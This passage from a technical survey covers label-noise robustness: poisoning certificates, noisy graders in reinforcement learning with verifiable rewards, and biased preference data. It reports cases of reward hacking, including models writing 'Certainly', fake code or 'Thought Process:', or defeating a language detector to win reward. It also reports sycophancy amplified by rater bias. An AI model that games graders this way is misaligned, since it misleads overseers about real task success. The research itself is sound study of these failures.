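| Dataset (training labels) | Parts | Accuracy without attack | Average accuracy of one classifier | Flips covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000) | 1,200 | 95.6% | 80.8% | 485 |
| MNIST (60,000) | 3,000 | 93.9% | 57.7% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 90.9% | 89.1% | 25 |
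| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 1,000 | 89.0% | 75.8% | 392 |
| German traffic signs (39,209) | 400 | 95.8% | 83.6% | 176 |

More parts allow a larger lead in the vote but leave each classifier with fewer labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is guaranteed to stay at 50 per cent or more under any attack that flips 392 labels, or 0.8 per cent of the total. Actual accuracy would probably be higher, because the calculation allows for a different set of flips for every test image.

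Protection is much weaker if the adversary can also add or remove images. The unlabelled images are then no longer trustworthy, so the classifiers cannot share features learned from them. On CIFAR-10 the best version protected against nine added or removed images, with an accuracy of 70.2 per cent before any attack.

The voting certificate assumes that a single flip is enough to change a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flips each classifier can withstand. It relies on the fact that an extremely wide neural network behaves like a simpler model, which in the settings studied predicts by a weighted vote of the training labels. For two classes, the adversary's best attack is to flip the labels that add the most weight to the current prediction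 until the prediction changes, and counting those flips gives the exact limit.

With one such model on CIFAR-10, splitting the training set into ten parts certified a median of 219 flips, while splitting it into 1,000 parts certified only 173, so heavy partitioning can waste the robustness of the individual classifiers. These medians include only correctly classified images, which makes them more lenient than the measure in the table, and 219 is still below Levine and Feizi's 392. The new method does better against large attacks. A single network trained on all the labels kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2 per cent of the labels, whereas a vote among 1,000 classifiers can never certify more than 500. The new certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, but the approximation for finite networks improves with width.

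Even 2 per cent is small compared with ordinary labelling errors. When one crowd worker labelled each CIFAR-10 image, about 18 per cent of the labels were wrong. On easy tasks, guarantees can cover a much larger share of flipped labels. A special version of Levine and Feizi's method for distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens had a certified accuracy of 95.5 per cent against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels, or 46 per cent.

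## Noisy preferences and imperfect graders in training language models

Language models are trained partly on judgements of their own answers. A grader marks an answer right or wrong, or a person picks the better of two answers, and training makes the favoured answers more likely. Both kinds of judgement contain errors. Much of the earlier theory still applies, but here the model produces the examples, so training can push it towards answers that were wrongly favoured.

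### An imperfect grader and the best policy

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several answers to each question and a grader gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The grader may compare the answer with a key, run a program against tests or ask another language model for a verdict. Researchers call the model in training a policy. Suppose the grader accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, whatever the question and the answer. Then

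expected reward = (1 − b) × accuracy + a × (1 − accuracy) = a + (1 − a − b) × accuracy.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, a policy that is right 70 per cent of the time earns an average reward of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, and a perfect one earns 0.70. As long as a + b is below one, the more accurate policy earns more, even when a and b differ.

Unequal noise rates changed which spam filter was best, because a filter could gain by trading one kind of mistake for the other. The grader's error rates depend on whether an answer is right, not on its class. All right answers share one chance of a reward and all wrong answers share another, so a model cannot gain from such a trade. Symmetric noise over c classes is a special case, with b = ρ and a = ρ/(c − 1).

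If the error rates vary between questions but a + b stays below one for each, answering every question correctly still earns the most reward. A policy that cannot answer them all correctly may earn more by being accurate mainly where the grading is reliable, as with the two classifiers in the two-region example.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with others to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes a, and the noise shrinks what remains. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) derive the shrinkage factor in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. It is about 0.46 for the policy earning 0.55.

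Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, conclude that random errors slow training but don't change where it ends, as long as a + b is below one. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the final accuracy is strictly lower. The results differ because of a penalty that many training programs add to keep the policy close to the starting model. Noise shrinks the differences in reward but not the penalty. If the program skips the division by the standard deviation, training on noisy rewards with a penalty of weight β has the same optimum as training on clean rewards with a weight of β/(1 − a − b). In the example, the noise in effect doubles the penalty.

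### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python problems without such a penalty, and flipped the test results at random. The model solved 12.8 per cent of the validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Wrong answers accepted (a) | Right answers rejected (b) | 1 − a − b | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
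| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Training helps when a + b is below one, does almost nothing when it equals one, and ruins the model when it is just above one. The two rows at 0.3 show that false acceptances hurt training more than false rejections here. The identity doesn't describe how fast the model learns, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain the gap, because it gives each rewarded answer a large weight when few answers earn a reward.

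These runs stopped after two passes through the data, while accuracy was still rising, so they cannot show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether noisy training could catch up by generating many more answers per question, using two smaller Qwen2.5 models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A gap in accuracy between noisy and clean training remained.

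El Mansouri and colleagues apply the unbiased loss correction to rewards, replacing each reward r with (r − a)/(1 − a − b). The table shows some of their results with injected errors, as percentage accuracy under a perfect grader. MATH is a harder set of mathematics problems.

| Model and task | a, b | Clean rewards | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
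| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

This version of the algorithm subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the a in the correction cancels, leaving only multiplication by 1/(1 − a − b). This multiplication restores the balance between reward and penalty but cannot change which answers training favours. In the third row, the corrected run beats the clean run by five points. Anyone with clean rewards could add the same noise to them, so the clean run was evidently not the best this model could do.

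They also trained with existing reward models, which are neural networks that score answers, and estimated the error rates from a checked sample. One of these, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 39 per cent of right ones. With this grader, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent. The other gains were 2.3 to 4.5 points on mathematics and 0.1 to 1.5 on code. The wrong answers in the checked sample were made by changing numbers in right answers or adding bugs to them, so the estimated error rates may not match the rates for mistakes made by the model being trained.

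Random errors can affect single answers or whole groups of answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. When they reversed the test results for whole groups 20 per cent of the time, the average score stayed within a point of the 0.890 from clean training, and at 30 per cent it fell by about two points. The confidence intervals are also consistent with larger losses. At a rate of 10 per cent, the best score was 0.891 when whole groups were reversed and 0.864 when single answers were reversed independently, compared with 0.900 for clean training. The 0.864 comes from only two runs. Reversing a whole group exactly reverses the comparison between its answers, so the average signal only shrinks, while independent reversals also scramble the comparison within a group.

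Tolerance of grader errors varies a good deal between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors. In one, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on a standard mathematics test, against 75.9 with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

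Results from Qwen models on that test need particular caution. When given the first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for more than half of them, which suggests that the problems were in its training data. Training it with random rewards raised its score by 21 points, and researchers still disagree about why. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

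### Wrong answer keys

A mistake in an answer key repeats every time the question comes up. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that the mistake misleads training only if the model can produce the wrong answer in the key. Otherwise no answer earns a reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

When answers are open-ended, an arbitrary wrong answer key rarely matches anything the model writes. If 70 per cent of keys are wrong in this way, a is close to 0 and b is 0.7, so the signal is weak but still points in the right direction. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models tolerated up to 70 per cent wrong keys on mathematics and science, while Llama models, and Qwen on graph problems, deteriorated at 50 per cent.

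Wrong answer keys that match the model's usual mistakes are more harmful. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a dataset whose keys came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own errors and which earlier work had treated as entirely wrong. They had to remove 16.4 per cent of the entries, mostly because the "wrong" answers were right. After training on the rest, the same model was 8.5 to 10 points less accurate than after training on correct keys. Its average reward during training was 149 per cent higher than with correct keys, because it already tended to give the wrong answers in the keys.

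When half of the answer keys were wrong, none of five modified algorithms closed the gap. One was a noise correction by Cai and colleagues, which Zhu and Kang supplied with the true error rates. Average error rates help little here because, on a question with a wrong key, the grader always accepts one wrong answer and rejects every right one. The noise is therefore not class-preserving on that question, and rescaling the reward cannot change the order of the answers.

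Real mistakes by annotators did similar harm. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected examples than on the originals.

### Wrong answers that earn more than right ones

If the grader with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 instead accepts one particular kind of wrong answer 90 per cent of the time, a policy that produces only this kind earns 0.90, compared with 0.55 for the policy that is right 70 per cent of the time and 0.70 for a perfect one. Training then makes these answers common, even if only one wrong answer in fifty is of this kind at the start. At that frequency, they raise the average acceptance rate by less than two percentage points, which an audit of the grader would hardly detect.

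The best policy under an imperfect grader is also the best under a perfect one if, for every question, the answer most likely to be accepted is right. False rejections therefore tend to be less harmful than false acceptances. If a grader rejects right answers in one format, the policy can switch to another format and still score as well. But if it accepts a kind of wrong answer more often than any right one, training will favour the wrong answer, however long it continues.

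In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both cases on sums of decimal numbers, with Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. Moderate random errors only delayed learning, and so did rejecting a common format. Even a grader that rejected every right answer in English caused only a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that defeated the language detector.

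False acceptances did lasting damage. When the grader accepted answers close to the true sum, accuracy soon stopped rising because almost every answer came to earn a reward. Accepting close answers on only one side of the true sum halved the range of accepted errors but gave worse results, apparently because it pushed the model steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

Egashira and colleagues also had the grader accept any answer containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6 per cent with clean grading, levelled off at 64.3 per cent when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6 per cent when it was "python". The model could add "Certainly" to a correct calculation, but "python" led it to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. Using a perfect grader at every tenth step was enough to repair most of the plateaus, but preventing the collapse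 with "python" required one at every second step.

Graders in use make both kinds of error. On one mathematics test, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a grader rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. The value of 1 − a − b was 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the language model, but this difference understates the risk of training with the language model if the policy can learn which wrong answers pass. In another study in the review, 94 per cent of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted it.

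Tests for programs also have gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two coding suites in which the tests for 25 to 28.5 per cent of tasks accepted a wrong program. A policy does not always exploit such gaps. Gupta and Joshi report a case where leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

### Random flips in preference data

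For many tasks nobody can write a grader, so people compare pairs of answers. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score and assumes that people prefer one answer to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. A 90 per cent preference corresponds to a gap of 2.20. If each recorded choice flips with probability 0.2, the recorded preference falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

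A flip rate below one half preserves every majority preference, but not the sizes of the gaps between scores. The table shows three answers whose true scores are 2.20 apart.

| Comparison | True preference | True gap | Recorded preference | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| B over C | 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| A over C | 98.8% | 4.39 | 79.3% | 1.34 |

The two steps of 1.05 should add up to 2.09, allowing for rounding, but the direct comparison implies 1.34, so no set of scores fits all three rows. The hypothesis class is again restricted, since it contains the true scores but nothing that matches the noisy preferences exactly.

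The misfit can rank the wrong answer first. Suppose a fourth answer, D, has a true lead of 5.0 over C, which makes it better than A. Raters compare A with B, B with C, and D only with C. After flips, D appears to lead C by 1.36 and A appears to lead C by 2.09, so the fitted scores rank A above D. The same comparisons would give the right order without flips, but with flips, collecting more of them would not correct the ranking.

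### Robust preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on such comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores each answer as β times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. Training uses the logistic loss to fit the differences between these scores to the recorded choices. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) describes how randomly flipped choices bias this loss, and credits Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) with an unbiased version.

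Robust DPO is the unbiased loss correction with equal error rates. At a flip rate of 0.2, it takes 1.33 times the loss for the recorded choice and subtracts 0.33 times the loss for the opposite choice. This correction makes the implied gaps add up again. The designer must know the flip rate, and the rate must be the same for every pair.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SymPO, a method that does not require knowing the rate at which preference labels are flipped. SymPO replaces the logistic loss with a symmetric one, such as the sigmoid loss, so the symmetric-loss theorem covers uniform flips at any rate below one half.

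They also allow for unequal error rates. Suppose raters err 10 per cent of the time when the better answer comes first and 30 per cent when it comes second. Randomly swapping the two answers, along with the label, combines the two error rates without changing the gap between the answers' scores. If the better answer originally comes first half the time, every pair then has an error rate of 20 per cent.

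That argument works only if an answer's position is unrelated to its content. Nishimori and colleagues motivate the argument with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model. This annotator's error rate is 0 when GPT-4's answer is better and 1 when it is worse, but their theorem requires both rates to be below one half. Swapping the answers' positions does not spread the errors over other pairs.

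Training with a symmetric loss aims to learn which answers are better, but not by how much. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the correct order is enough for the trained policy to earn a higher true reward than the starting model, provided the data cover every possible pair. The proof does not guarantee the best policy. They also report that SymPO improved language models trained on noisy preferences.

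Two other variants are Dr. DPO, which uses a more cautious objective, and ROPO, which filters suspect comparisons. According to Nishimori and colleagues, both have extra settings to tune.

### Preferences that raters share

Random flips pull preferences towards an even split, but a bias that raters share adds a reward gap between equally good answers. Suppose one answer agrees with the user, an equally good one corrects a mistake, and raters choose the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time. The implied reward gap is only 0.2. The best policy for a reward with penalty weight β multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(gap/β), so at β = 0.1 a model that began by agreeing half the time ends up agreeing 88 per cent of the time.

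Length is the best-documented example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are slightly over-represented among the preferred ones and that training greatly amplifies this skew. The skew is hard to remove because a longer answer is sometimes better. Two methods for removing the influence of length lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response.

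The evidence on agreement with the user is more mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the effect size differed between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, as when the user's statement was correct, and raters who reward agreement in such cases are not making an error.

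Reward models trained on such data do show a bias towards agreeing with the user. The bias was statistically significant in all five models that *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested, though much weaker in the four newer ones than in the oldest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took a set of prompts that contained a user's mistaken view and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The share of prompts where the agreeing answers had the higher average score was similar across question sets and types of reward model.

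An average over prompts can hide this problem, because training pushes the model towards agreement wherever agreement scores higher. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a related theoretical result, in which the direction of the drift depends on the covariance between agreement and learned reward among the starting model's answers. The corrections for random flips do not remove this covariance, because they assume that errors are unrelated to content.

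### Learning from a weaker model

Labels can also come from another language model. Burns and colleagues (2023) trained large models on labels from smaller ones and found that the student could outperform its teacher, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates the puzzle with a student whose accuracy rises from 60 to 75 per cent after it learns from a teacher that is only 70 per cent accurate. It suggests that the explanation may be complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has knowledge the other lacks.

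If a teacher always gives the same label to the same input, its errors are an extreme kind of non-uniform label noise, because the error rate at each input is either 0 or 1. If the teacher is 70 per cent accurate, a student that copies it has the same accuracy and a noisy risk of zero. To reach 75 per cent, the student must disagree with at least 5 per cent of the teacher's labels, which raises its noisy risk. With unlimited data and a class that contains the teacher's rule, minimising the noisy risk therefore produces a student that copies the teacher, including its errors.

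*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports this in language models trained on the outputs of smaller ones. The student did better than the teacher only when the training data were limited. With enough data, its loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. Any gain over the teacher must therefore come from something that keeps the student from imitating it perfectly.

One possible explanation is what the student learned in earlier training. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a simplified network in which the student has already learned a hard skill that the teacher cannot learn. The student then learns an easier, specialised skill from the teacher's imperfect labels and combines the two. If it trains on those labels for too long, it can lose the hard skill.

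Another explanation is averaging. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that the expected gap in risk between student and teacher depends on how much their predictions differ. The student is more likely to outperform its teacher when its predictions are close to the average across all the teachers that the same training could have produced. Averaging smooths out the mistakes peculiar to one teacher but keeps those that all of them share.

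Held-out labels from the same teacher are a poor guide to when to stop training, because the student's agreement with them can keep rising while it learns the teacher's mistakes and its true accuracy falls.
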